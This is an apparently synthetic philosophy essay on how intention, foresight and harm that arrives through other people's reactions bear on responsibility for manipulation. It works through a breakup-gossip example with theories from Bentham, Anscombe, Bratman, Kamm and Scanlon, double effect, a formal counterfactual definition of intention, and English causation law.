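# Intention and responsibility for manipulative behaviour: harms that are aimed at, harms that are known, and harms that come about through other people's reactions

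## Three questions to ask about a harm: was it aimed at, was it known, and did it come through other people?

Moral philosophers, along with some lawyers and psychologists, study how much people's responsibility for harmful manipulation depends on what they had in mind. Philosophers and lawyers have long distinguished harm that a person intends from harm that they merely expect, and both from harm caused by carelessness or bad luck. These distinctions are harder to draw for manipulation because the harm often comes through other people, who believe a story, take a side or end a friendship for reasons of their own.

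Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion, and gives everyday examples such as guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, overstating the case for one option, and threatening to sulk. Theorists disagree about what these tactics have in common and whether a manipulator must intend to manipulate. For now, manipulation can be roughly described as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable.

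### Dana and Rob

Dana and Rob have split up. Dana tells their mutual friends that Rob betrayed her, and over the next few weeks the friends stop calling him and don't invite him on the summer trip. In all five versions below, Dana uses the same words and believes them, but her account is one-sided because she leaves out her own part in the breakup. The versions differ only in her state of mind and her history.

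*Vengeful Dana* wants Rob to suffer. She tells his friends her story so that they will drop him and he will be lonely. An aim is an effect that a person acts to bring about, either as an end or as a means to an end, so the loss of his friends and his loneliness are both aims of hers. His suffering is her superordinate aim, the one that explains why she pursues the others.

*Strategic Dana* does not care how Rob feels. She wants the friends on her side and thinks they cannot stay loyal to both her and Rob, so she still aims to make him lose them, but only as a means. If he were not upset and found new friends within a week, she would have everything she wanted, while vengeful Dana would have failed.

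*Knowing Dana* wants comfort. She has been through breakups in this group before and is all but certain that the friends who comfort her will also drop Rob. That is no part of why she talks to them. Rob's loss is a known side effect: an effect that a person expects with near certainty but does not act in order to produce. She brings it about knowingly. (Philosophers have several tests for whether an effect really is only a side effect; here Dana's mind is simply stipulated.)

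*Habitual Dana* wants comfort too. She has told much the same story after each of her last four breakups. Each time the ex lost the friends, and she has never noticed. The loss is a systematic effect, which means it recurs whenever she behaves this way, whatever she has in mind. The friends rally round her, which feels good, so she turns to them in the same way next time. Their rallying is the function of the habit, which means it is the effect that explains why the behaviour persists, whether or not anyone intends it. When these friends rally round one person, they drop the other, so the harm comes along with the function.

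*Unlucky Dana* has never done this before. Whenever a couple in the group has split up, her friends have stayed close to both people, and she has no reason to expect anything else. This time they drop Rob, and the harm to him is accidental.

Criminal law has names for the states of mind between knowing Dana's and unlucky Dana's. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US state criminal statutes, distinguishes four states of mind. A person causes a result purposely if it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if he is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligent if he should be aware of such a risk but is not. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

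Dropping a friend is not a crime, but the legal terms are still useful here. Vengeful Dana and strategic Dana both act purposely, because the definition of purpose covers means as well as ends. If Dana thought there was a fair chance that the friends would turn on Rob and went ahead anyway, she consciously took a risk. She was reckless only if that risk was unjustified, and someone whose relationship has just ended has a decent reason to talk to her friends. Habitual Dana may be negligent. It would be harsh to say that she should have seen the pattern after one breakup, but much less harsh after four, when four former boyfriends are missing from every party.

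### The route of the harm

In all five versions, the harm reaches Rob through the friends. It is a mediated effect, meaning one that comes about through another person's reaction to what the agent did. A mediated harm can still be intended, as it is when vengeful Dana plans to hurt Rob through the friends' reactions. Nor does a harm have to be intended just because it is direct. Suppose that Rob lives next door and Dana's music keeps him awake. No one else's reaction is involved, but Dana could have any of the five attitudes towards his lost sleep.

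| Dana's attitude to the harm | Through other people: the friends drop Rob | Direct: her music keeps Rob awake |
|---|---|---|
| Superordinate aim | She wants him lonely and miserable | She wants him exhausted and miserable |
| Means | She needs him gone to have the friends on her side | She wants him tired for an interview, because they are after the same job |
| Known side effect | She wants comfort and knows what the friends will do | She wants music and knows how thin the wall is |
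| Unnoticed systematic effect | Each breakup costs an ex his friends; the friends' rallying keeps the habit going | Each breakup costs a neighbour his sleep; the calm she gets from the music keeps the habit going |
| Accident | Friends who never took sides before take hers | A fault in the stereo turns the volume up while she is out |

The route also matters because it separates the person Dana influences from the person she harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case of this kind from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. The malingerer has given the officer a false belief but has changed only the psychiatrist's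 situation. Dana's friends are in something like the officer's position. Rob is even further removed from the influence than the psychiatrist, because nobody is trying to get him to do anything. If Dana manipulates anyone, she manipulates the friends, although Rob is the one harmed.

*Venting makes people prefer—and preferentially support—us over those we vent about* (Krems, Merrie and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,723 American participants, most of whom imagined a good friend complaining about a mutual friend who had cancelled dinner at the last minute. In one condition the speaker sounded hurt and frustrated. In another the speaker made the same complaint but opened with an insult. Participants rated how much they liked and felt close to each friend on a scale from −5 to +5. In the first experiment, the hurt speaker scored 1.74 and the absent friend −0.41. When the speaker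 opened with an insult, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.69 for the speaker and 0.63 for the absent friend. In a later experiment, participants divided ten raffle tickets for a car between the two friends. On average, they gave the speaker 6.28 tickets when the speaker sounded hurt and 5.71 when the speaker opened with an insult.

So complaints like Dana's can turn listeners against the absent party, and Krems and colleagues note that this can happen without the speaker consciously intending harm. In the last experiment, which is the most relevant to Dana, listeners no longer preferred the speaker when the story hinted that the speaker was jealous of the absent friend. Vengeful Dana therefore has good reason to appear to be knowing or habitual Dana, and friends who see only a hurt person may have no way to tell which of them they are comforting. However, the experiments used imagined scenes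 between same-sex friends, not former couples, and liking someone a little less is much milder than dropping them.

Reynolds, Maner and Baumeister (2025), in *Bless her heart*, asked 663 people whether they had meant to hurt someone's reputation in their most recent conversation about a person who was not there. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("definitely"), women averaged 1.54 and men 1.98. If those answers are accurate, speakers like the vengeful Dana are rare. But the answers may not be accurate, because earlier research found that girls and women seem more indirectly aggressive when other people describe their behaviour than when they describe it themselves, which could be denial or a real failure to notice. In a further, face-to-face study, gossip that a woman phrased as concern damaged opinions of its target as much as openly malicious gossip did, and listeners liked the gossiper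 better. The experimenters varied the wording and not anyone's actual motives, but the result still means that the amount of damage to Rob is poor evidence of what Dana wanted.

### Three things "responsible" can mean

The question throughout this report is which of these differences should change what others may fairly say about Dana and what they may do about her. "Dana is responsible for what happened to Rob" is too vague an answer, because it can mean at least three things.

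Calling Dana responsible can mean that her conduct expresses who she is. Gary Watson named this attributability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* contrasts it with what he called accountability. As Neil Levy summarises it, conduct is attributable to a person when it shows what she is like and what she cares about. Vengeful Dana's conduct shows malice, and strategic Dana's shows that she will treat Rob as an obstacle. It is less clear what habitual Dana's conduct shows. She may just be unobservant, or she may never have noticed what happens to her exes because they stop mattering to her once a relationship is over.

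It can also mean that she deserves blame, which is accountability. Holding someone accountable means demanding better of her and responding adversely when she falls short, which raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines an evil dictator who raises JoJo to be a sadist like himself. JoJo's cruelty is entirely his own and he is happy with it, yet Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong. Some philosophers, whom others call attributionists, reject the separation between attributability and accountability. They hold that blame requires only that conduct reflect a person's judgements or attitudes in the right way. On their view, habitual Dana's indifference, if that is what it is, would be enough, whereas on a view like Wolf's we would first have to ask whether she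 was capable of seeing what was wrong.

Blame also depends on attitude. P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped most later work on the subject. In it, he observed that people resent an injury far more when it comes from contempt or malice than when the same injury is an accident. Someone who pleads accident is offering an excuse, by denying that the act showed the ill will it seemed to show. Strawson distinguished such excuses from cases where one cannot reasonably demand better of the person, such as a young child. "I never noticed" is an excuse of this kind. Its strength depends on whether Dana should have noticed, since responsibility for an outcome usually requires that the person was aware of the likely consequences, or could and should have been.

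Finally, it can mean that Dana has a duty to repair the harm or to stop causing it, and either duty can hold without a finding of fault. Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, gives the example of unavoidably tripping someone. The person who did it is not to blame but still owes an apology and should help the other up. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, imagines a careful builder who finishes a college dormitory late after an improbable run of strikes, accidents and bad weather. The builder did nothing wrong, yet he owes the college an explanation and an apology, and depending on the contract he may have to accept less money. On Adams's account, the builder owns the outcome because he owned the risks of his decisions.

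This may not apply to unlucky Dana. The builder signed a contract, and the drivers in another of Adams's examples know that they are doing something dangerous. Talking to friends after a breakup involves no contract and is not a recognised danger, and people would stop confiding in friends if they had to answer for whatever those friends did next. But the duty can be as small as the one Honoré describes. Unlucky Dana can tell the friends that she never wanted them to drop Rob, which takes little effort and may get him his summer trip back.

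The duty to stop concerns future harm. Derk Pereboom, who denies that anyone deserves blame in the usual sense, still counts protecting potential victims among the good reasons for confronting a wrongdoer. By that standard, habitual Dana may need more attention than vengeful Dana, if vengeful Dana hates only Rob, because habitual Dana is likely to treat her next boyfriend the same way. Suppose one of the friends talks with her about what happened to her last four boyfriends. This doesn't make anything she has already done worse, but if she tells the story the same way after the next breakup, she will be harming her ex knowingly, or at least taking a risk she has been warned about.

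## How philosophers separate what is aimed at from what is only foreseen

Once a friend has warned habitual Dana, she can no longer say that she never noticed. But knowing that a harm will follow is different from aiming at it. So far Dana's state of mind has been stipulated, but her friends would have to work it out, and philosophers disagree about what to look for.

### Bentham's stag hunt and Anscombe's "Why?"

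Jeremy Bentham drew the basic distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He calls a consequence directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act, and obliquely intentional when the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect of it was not one of those causes. A directly intentional consequence is ultimately intentional if the prospect of it would have been enough to move the person by itself, and mediately intentional if it moved the person only because it led to something else.

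His example is Sir Walter Tyrrel, whose arrow killed King William II of England on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel shot the king out of hatred, for the pleasure of destroying him, the death was ultimately intentional. If he killed him to rob the body, the death was mediately intentional. If he was aiming at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king as the stag, and shot anyway, the death was obliquely intentional. If the king's death never crossed his mind, it was unintentional.

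Vengeful, strategic and knowing Dana fit the first three versions quite well, and habitual and unlucky Dana belong with the last. But oblique intention is broader than a known side effect. Tyrrel thinks he may well hit the king, whereas knowing Dana is almost certain that Rob will lose his friends. A lawyer using the Model Penal Code would probably call Tyrrel reckless.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a way to find out which prospects were links in the chain, which Bentham does not, and it is to ask "Why?". An action is intentional if that question applies to it in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person replies, "I did not know I was doing that." According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), it also does not apply if she knows what she is doing only because she noticed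 it, as an onlooker might. The same action can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another. Oedipus intentionally struck a man, but he did not know the man was his father, so he did not intentionally strike his father.

Anscombe's main example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm up and down to pump, pumps to fill the water supply, and fills it to poison the people inside. Each answer to the question "Why?" gives a further description of the same action, and the last one gives the intention behind the rest. If the man merely knows that the water is poisoned, he might answer that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, this kind of answer does not mark an action as intentional, so he poisons the household knowingly but not intentionally, even though he pumps intentionally.

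Vengeful Dana tells the story so that Rob's friends will drop him, and she wants them to drop him so that he will be lonely. Her answers to "What for?" stop there. Anscombe thinks the question no longer makes sense once a person has said what is desirable about the thing she wants, so it is a good way to find a superordinate aim. Vengeful Dana might also answer, "Because of what he did to me." Anscombe classes revenge as a backward-looking motive because this answer refers to something in the past rather than a future effect. The answer therefore doesn't state an aim, but it only makes sense if Dana believes she is harming Rob.

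Dana may lie about her intention or be mistaken about it. Anscombe offers a partial check, because someone who does one thing in order to bring about another cannot accept that it won't work and still have that intention. If Dana came to believe that these friends would never drop Rob, she would lose her reason for talking to them if she was doing it for revenge, but would carry on if she had only foreseen that they would drop him.

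### Bratman's two bombers

People's actions over the following weeks are often better evidence of their intentions than their words. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of partly filled-in plans, with roles in the reasoning that fills in the rest. His best-known illustration, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes at length, compares two pilots who want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because the children's deaths will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows the blast will also kill the children in the school next door and has worried a lot about this, but he has decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths.

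A person who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full, but Strategic Bomber does not. An intention also rules out conflicting plans. If a colleague suggests a troop movement that would make the enemy evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has to reject it, while Strategic Bomber can welcome it. Finally, a person who intends a result adjusts their efforts until they have secured it. If the children leave for the countryside the night before, Terror Bomber needs a new target, while Strategic Bomber takes off as planned.

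The same signs could help Rob's friends tell the two Danas apart. Vengeful Dana has to think about whom to tell first. She can't encourage anyone to invite Rob on the summer trip, and if one friend goes on seeing him, she has a reason to take that friend aside and tell him more. Knowing Dana could speak up for Rob without giving up anything she wants.

But a person can have an aim without showing all these signs. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, imagines a party guest whose mortal enemy asks for a tray of nuts. The guest had no plan to kill anyone, but notices that the enemy is deathly allergic to these nuts, and so passes them. The killing is still intentional, even though the guest never searched for a means and won't try anything else if the enemy decides not to eat. Similarly, a friend might ask Dana how she is, and Dana might answer honestly because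 she realises that the answer will destroy Rob's standing in the group, though she would never have raised the subject herself. Much everyday spite is probably like this, and it leaves very little evidence.

### A counterfactual test, with numbers

For a single conversation, it may help to ask what Dana would have done if the conversation had made no difference to Rob. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses this idea to define intention. Roughly, a person intends an effect if she would have acted differently had her action not influenced whether the effect occurred.

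Suppose Dana can either tell the friends her story or see a counsellor. Telling the friends would bring her comfort, which she values at 7, and get Rob excluded, which she values at 5. Seeing the counsellor would bring her comfort that she values at 8 and have no effect on Rob. Dana tells the friends, because 12 is more than 8. She is aiming at Rob's exclusion, because if telling the friends had no effect on him, it would be worth only 7 to her and she would see the counsellor instead.

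If the comfort she gets from the friends rises to 10, telling them is worth 15 to her. It would still be worth 10 if Rob kept his friends, so she would tell them anyway. By the rough test, she no longer intends his exclusion, even though she wants it as much as before and only the comfort has changed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with a murderer, Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Each death is worth 50 to him, and he would plant the bomb for either one. Taking away one death therefore never changes his mind, and by the rough test he intends neither. (Bentham had a term for effects like these. He called an effect "inexclusively" intentional when the prospect of another effect was acting on the will at the same time.)

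Their solution is to test effects in groups. Take some of the effects of what the person did, and suppose that they were going to happen whatever she chose. If one of her alternatives would then have been at least as good, and no smaller group of effects would have been enough to make it so, she intended everything in that group. In symbols, a person who does *a* intends to affect *O* if there is a set of effects *O′* that contains *O*, such that

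EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with *O′* fixed as *a* would leave it)

and no smaller part of *O′* meets the same condition. EU is expected utility, the value of the possible results weighted by how likely the person thinks they are, and *a′* ranges over the alternatives chosen for comparison.

The table shows what each option is worth to Dana when different effects are settled in advance.

| Settled in advance | Friends, comfort 7 | Counsellor | Friends, comfort 10 | Counsellor |
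|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Rob's exclusion | 12 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| Her level of comfort | 12 | 7 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 |

When the friends' comfort is worth 7, settling Rob's exclusion is enough to send her to the counsellor, so she intends the exclusion. When it is worth 10, settling either effect alone is not enough, but settling both is. She therefore intends both, and this removes the difficulty with several sufficient aims.

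What Dana counts as intending depends on which alternatives we compare. With comfort at 7, she does not count as intending to be comforted, because the counsellor would have comforted her more. If we instead compare telling the friends with saying nothing to anyone, which has a value of 0, she intends both the comfort and the exclusion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, calling intention "model dependent" and allowing that people can disagree about which model is right.

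The definition also turns small pleasures into aims, which is harder to accept. Suppose that the friends' comfort is worth 10 to knowing Dana and that Rob's exclusion gives her a slight satisfaction worth 1, so telling the friends is worth 11. If only her comfort is settled, talking to the counsellor is worth 10. The exclusion has to be settled too for that to be as good a choice, which means that she intended it. Now suppose that embarrassment lowers the value of telling the friends by 1.5, to 9.5. Settling her comfort is then enough, and she no longer intends the exclusion. But whether Dana meant to hurt Rob should not depend on how embarrassing the conversation was. Bratman's approach does better here. If she would do nothing to bring the exclusion about and could cheerfully help to prevent it, then she is pleased by it but is not aiming at it.

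Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness without reference to intention. They measure how much more likely the person's action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, and reduce that figure if the alternative was costly. Suppose, leaving the counsellor aside, that Dana could have told the friends and also asked them to stand by Rob. That would have cut the chance of his losing them from 0.9 to 0.1, at a cost to her pride of 2. If we set the scale for costs at 10, her blameworthiness is 0.8 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.64, whether she is vengeful or knowing. The probabilities need not be the ones she had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend judging a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. Habitual Dana, who could have noticed what happened to four exes, is in much the same position.

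### The host who counts on her guests

Frances Kamm rejects the counterfactual test for a different reason, which Liao sets out. A host wants to throw a party for fun. It will leave a big mess, and she wouldn't hold it if she had to clean up alone, but she foresees that her guests will feel indebted to her and help. Suppose the fun is worth 10, the mess −12, the help 12, and staying at home 0. The party is worth 10 with the help and −2 without it, so she goes ahead, but she would stay at home if she didn't expect the help. The counterfactual test therefore implies that she intends her guests to feel indebted and clean up.

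Kamm says that the host does not intend her guests to help. The host throws the party because they will help, but not in order to make them help. Her reason for having it is the fun, and the help only removes an objection to it. Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect is named for this third possibility, acting because of an effect without intending it, which she adds to intending an effect and merely foreseeing it.

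Whether the full definition supports Kamm here depends on what the help would be worth without the party. Suppose the help would then be worth nothing, because there would be nothing to clean. If the help were going to come anyway, staying at home would still be worth 0, and she would still want the party. If the fun were going to come anyway, staying at home would be worth 10, and she would have no reason to hold the party. So she intends the fun and not the help. But if her kitchen has been filthy for weeks, help might be worth 12 to her with or without a party, and then she does intend the help. The definition seems to give the right result in both cases.

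So Kamm is right about the ordinary host, who relies on the help without aiming at it. But this is true only as long as she does nothing extra to get it. If she sighs over the dishes or mentions what the food cost, she is trying to make her guests feel indebted.

Liao's better objection is that the host seems to be manipulating her guests even if she does not aim at their help. She has knowingly done something that will make them feel indebted, and it would be more respectful to ask. He compares her to someone who invites a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy the evening, but does so only because the friend will insist on paying. *Rethinking the Party Case* (2019) goes further and argues that whether we may make use of other people in this way depends on their independent rights, not on whether we intend their involvement. This is a good reason not to treat "I wasn't aiming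 at it" as a complete defence.

Dana could be in the host's position too. Suppose that the comfort she wants is worth 10 to her, and that once she has told her story, further evenings with Rob would be unbearable, a harm to her of 12. But the friends will drop him, so those evenings will never happen. She would keep quiet if he were going to stay, though she doesn't talk to them in order to get rid of him. Her decision depends on his exclusion, which makes it more than a known side effect. Rob could fairly object that she was counting on his loss, an objection he could not make to the Dana who only knew it would happen.

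### The doctrine of double effect

The distinction between aiming and foreseeing matters most in the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions for an act with both a good and a bad effect: the act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must not will the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be great enough to make up for the bad. In the Catholic tradition, the ban on causing an innocent person's death for the sake of a good end is absolute. In milder versions, causing harm as a means needs a stronger justification than causing the same harm as a side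 effect.

So the doctrine does not excuse every foreseen harm. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, whatever he intends. Michael Walzer adds that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some risk or give something up to keep the harm small. The doctrine therefore might not excuse knowing Dana. She meets the first three conditions, because talking to friends is not wrong, she doesn't want Rob to lose his friends, and his loss is not what comforts her. But it is doubtful that her comfort justifies the loss of his whole circle of friends, especially when she could have asked them to keep seeing him and did not.

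The standard test case for the doctrine of double effect is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think a bystander may divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but may not stop it by pushing someone in front of it. The doctrine seems to explain why, since only the pusher uses a death as a means. Judith Jarvis Thomson then imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will reach them anyway unless it hits the one person and stops. To save the five, the bystander who diverts it now needs the trolley to hit that person. Thomson thought diverting it was still permissible, because an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference.

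Kamm designed the Doctrine of Triple Effect partly to explain the loop case. On her view, the bystander diverts the trolley because it will hit the one, but not in order to hit him. Liao replies that the comparison with the party fails. The host's fun is separate from the help, but no one wants to save five people only from a trolley that comes from the front. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, does not share Thomson's intuition. He thinks that if the bystander diverts the trolley and then finds that she can free the man on the loop, she must free him, even though the five will then die. If so, it is hard to see how she was entitled to send the trolley at him. The loop case is weak evidence against double effect because intuitions about it are so divided.

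### The closeness problem

A bigger difficulty for double effect is that people can describe their aims so narrowly that they include no harm. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a man follows an instruction to sneak into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He argues that he intended only to kill a mammal. Terror Bomber could similarly argue that he intended only for the children to seem dead until the enemy surrendered, since that would be enough for his plan to work. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp begin *Quinn on Double Effect* with a Talmudic saying about this kind of excuse, that you cannot cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

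It is hard to say when two effects are too close together for someone to intend only one of them, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does not settle this. Under their definition, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man on the loop, but she intends his death only if we treat the collision and the death as one event. They suggest doing so if she cannot even imagine the collision without the death, but then we have to decide whether the two effects are too close to separate before we can apply the definition.

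Warren Quinn's solution is to ask instead whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in order to further a purpose through their involvement. If so, and if they were harmed as a result, the act needs more justification, even if the harm was of no use to the agent. This covers Terror Bomber, whose plan relies on involving the children whether or not he strictly needs them dead. But it also covers some acts that people admire. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade deliberately involves himself in saving the others, and defenders of double effect had wanted to treat his death as a side effect. Fischer and colleagues also doubt that Quinn's version avoids the closeness problem.

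Strategic Dana might offer the same excuse, that she only wanted the friends on her side. But she believes they can't be loyal to both her and Rob, so winning them over involves their leaving him, which is a loss to him. She therefore aims at his exclusion. She doesn't need him to be unhappy, so she only foresees his misery. On Quinn's view, this distinction doesn't help her much, because her plan still works through something she intends to happen to him.

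### Can a bad intention make an act impermissible?

Some philosophers accept the distinction between aims and side effects but deny that it affects what people may do. McMahan says that critics from several schools of thought have probably reduced double effect to a minority view among moral philosophers. He calls Thomson the most influential of these critics. T. M. Scanlon is another eminent critic.

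Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military plant next to a children's hospital. She says it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on which intention he finds when he looks inward, and that he should be looking at the plant, the children and the war instead. McMahan replies that people who believe in double effect have never recommended looking inward. A pilot who is still asking what is permissible usually hasn't settled on an intention yet. If he has already decided to kill the children in order to spread terror, he is asking whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and the answer is no.

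Thomson also imagines Alfred, who buys what he thinks is poison to hasten his dying wife's death. In fact it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it obvious that Alfred may give it to her. McMahan answers that Alfred may give it to her, but not with the intention of killing her. He admits that Alfred's mistake complicates matters, because what is permissible given the facts can differ from what is permissible given a person's beliefs.

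Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, tries to explain why double effect seems convincing even though he thinks it is mistaken. According to Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon thinks people confuse whether someone may do something with whether she gave the right weight to the right considerations in deciding to do it. If Dana breaks a promise for selfish reasons, her act is wrong because it breaks a promise. Her selfishness is grounds for criticizing how she decided, and it affects what Scanlon calls the meaning of the act, which is what her willingness to do it for that reason signifies to her and to others. Blame depends on meaning, so Dana may be much more to blame if she harms someone out of vengeance than if she only knows that her act will harm them, even if the act is equally permissible or impermissible in both cases.

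Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to things we can choose, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. McMahan replies that this argument has an absurd implication. His example is a man who could save a stranger with very little effort or risk. The only reason to do it is that the stranger needs help, and the man does not see that as a reason. If people cannot be required to act on reasons whose force they don't see, then he may let the stranger die.

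Kamm puts the objection from the victim's side. She argues that the bomber's victims have no right that he act only for good reasons, so they can complain about being bombed, but his motive gives them no further complaint. McMahan thinks this argument would also undermine the difference between killing and letting die, which Kamm wants to keep. Suppose an enemy is about to murder someone, and you could save the victim only by breaking several of your own bones, so you are allowed not to. It still seems wrong to shoot the victim yourself so that his organs can be used for transplants, although he would die either way. If he has a right against being killed that does not depend on how things turn out for him, then perhaps people also have a stronger right against intended harm.

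Karol Wołk points out that Scanlon is arguing against an absolutist version of double effect. Scanlon accepts that intention matters in some cases. A person's aims help predict what she will do next. They can also make an act impermissible when she misleads people about them, as when someone pretends to care about a rich relative's health in the hope of an inheritance. The wrong in such cases is the deception, or taking advantage of a mistake about one's motives.

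This matters for Dana, whose friends comfort her because they think she is hurt. In the experiments by Krems and colleagues, listeners stopped favouring a speaker once they had a hint that she was jealous. If the vengeful Dana lets her friends think that she only wants comfort, she wrongs them even on Scanlon's view. The knowing Dana does not deceive them about her reasons, although she may owe them a fuller account.

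It is less clear whether vengeful Dana's motive also makes what she does to Rob impermissible. Lillehammer describes a very similar case, in which I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in disgust. It is true, and they would have found out anyway, but I say it just to humiliate you. Scanlon could say that my motive shows I am a bully who will do it again, or that I broke a deeper rule against exploiting people's vulnerability. Lillehammer thinks neither explanation is needed, because my intention is part of what makes the act deliberate humiliation, and anyone who understands what is happening can see that this is wrong.

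He seems right about humiliation. Social exclusion is different, because Rob loses his friends whatever Dana intended, and he could have made the same requests of her beforehand, to tell the story fairly and to tell the friends that they needn't choose. Vengeful Dana and knowing Dana both failed to do this. Scanlon's view therefore fits the harm to Rob fairly well, and vengeful Dana's malice mostly adds blame.

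Even if a bad intention makes an act impermissible, other people may have little reason to prevent it. McMahan describes a commander who must destroy a military target and has two pilots. One has good intentions but would probably miss. The other is very skilled but wants to kill the children in the hospital next door. McMahan thinks the skilled pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may still send him. Similarly, if Rob had been violent and the group needed to know, a friend who recognised Dana's spite should still let her speak.

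### Harm as an end and harm as a means

Philosophers who debate double effect mostly group ends and means together and contrast both with side effects. Lillehammer complains that this leaves out the difference between aiming at something bad for its own sake and aiming at it as a means. This is the difference between vengeful Dana and strategic Dana.

One reason to think that harm is worse as an end than as a means is that harm as a means can sometimes be justified by what it achieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life and a dentist who probes a tooth to find out where it hurts. Both may regret the harm while they are causing it. Someone who wants the harm for its own sake can't regret it in that way, and she can't justify it as a way to achieve something else. Dana might say that Rob deserves it, but that is a claim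 about justice, and her one-sided story would be a poor way to establish it.

Strategic Dana's end is not nearly good enough to justify her means. Wanting to keep her friends is ordinary, but she has no right to have them to herself. Still, she gives Rob less to resent than vengeful Dana does, because she treats him as an obstacle, while vengeful Dana is glad that he suffers.

Vengeful Dana isn't necessarily the more dangerous of the two. Strategic Dana would do the same to anyone who stood between her and the group, while vengeful Dana may hate only Rob. But strategic Dana will stop once she has what she wants, and the friends could probably make her stop sooner by promising to stay close to her whatever happens with Rob. That promise wouldn't satisfy vengeful Dana, who might well start manipulating any new friends he makes.

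## When the harm comes about through another person's reaction

Vengeful Dana can finish her part in one evening by telling the friends her story. After that, the friends are the ones who hurt Rob. They are adults who know him, and any of them could have called him to ask for his side. If they chose freely to drop him, perhaps they are responsible for his loneliness and she is not. Criminal courts have faced this argument in much worse cases, where one person started a series of events and another person's act led to a death.

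### Free, deliberate and informed

Any harm depends on many things. Rob would still have his friends if Dana had kept quiet, but he also couldn't have lost them if he had never met them. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain which of the necessary factors count as causes for the purposes of legal responsibility. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), they thought courts rely on distinctions people already make in everyday life.

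Suppose one person creates a situation and a second person exploits it, without the two acting together. Hart and Honoré wrote that courts normally relieve the first person of criminal responsibility for the result if the second person's intervention is "free, deliberate, and informed". Lawyers say that such an intervention breaks the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) quotes Glanville Williams, who argued that I may urge you to do something and make it much more likely that you will, but I don't cause you to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. He meant that the law treats a person's choice as a new starting point when it assigns responsibility, even if the choice was predictable.

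*R v Kennedy (No 2)* is the leading English case. Simon Kennedy prepared heroin for a man who lived in the same hostel, and the man took it himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, quashed the conviction in 2007. The Times' *Regina v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) reported the judges' ruling that supplying a drug in this way is never manslaughter if a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes it.

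Lord Bingham, who gave the reasons in *Kennedy*, also listed exceptions. The principle does not protect the first person if the second is young, vulnerable or otherwise not fully responsible, or acts under duress, from necessity, or because of deception or a mistake. If a man sends a small boy into a shop to take a phone, the man commits the theft. Reflexes are an even clearer exception because the second person does not choose to act, as when Dana startles a waiter and he drops a tray on Rob.

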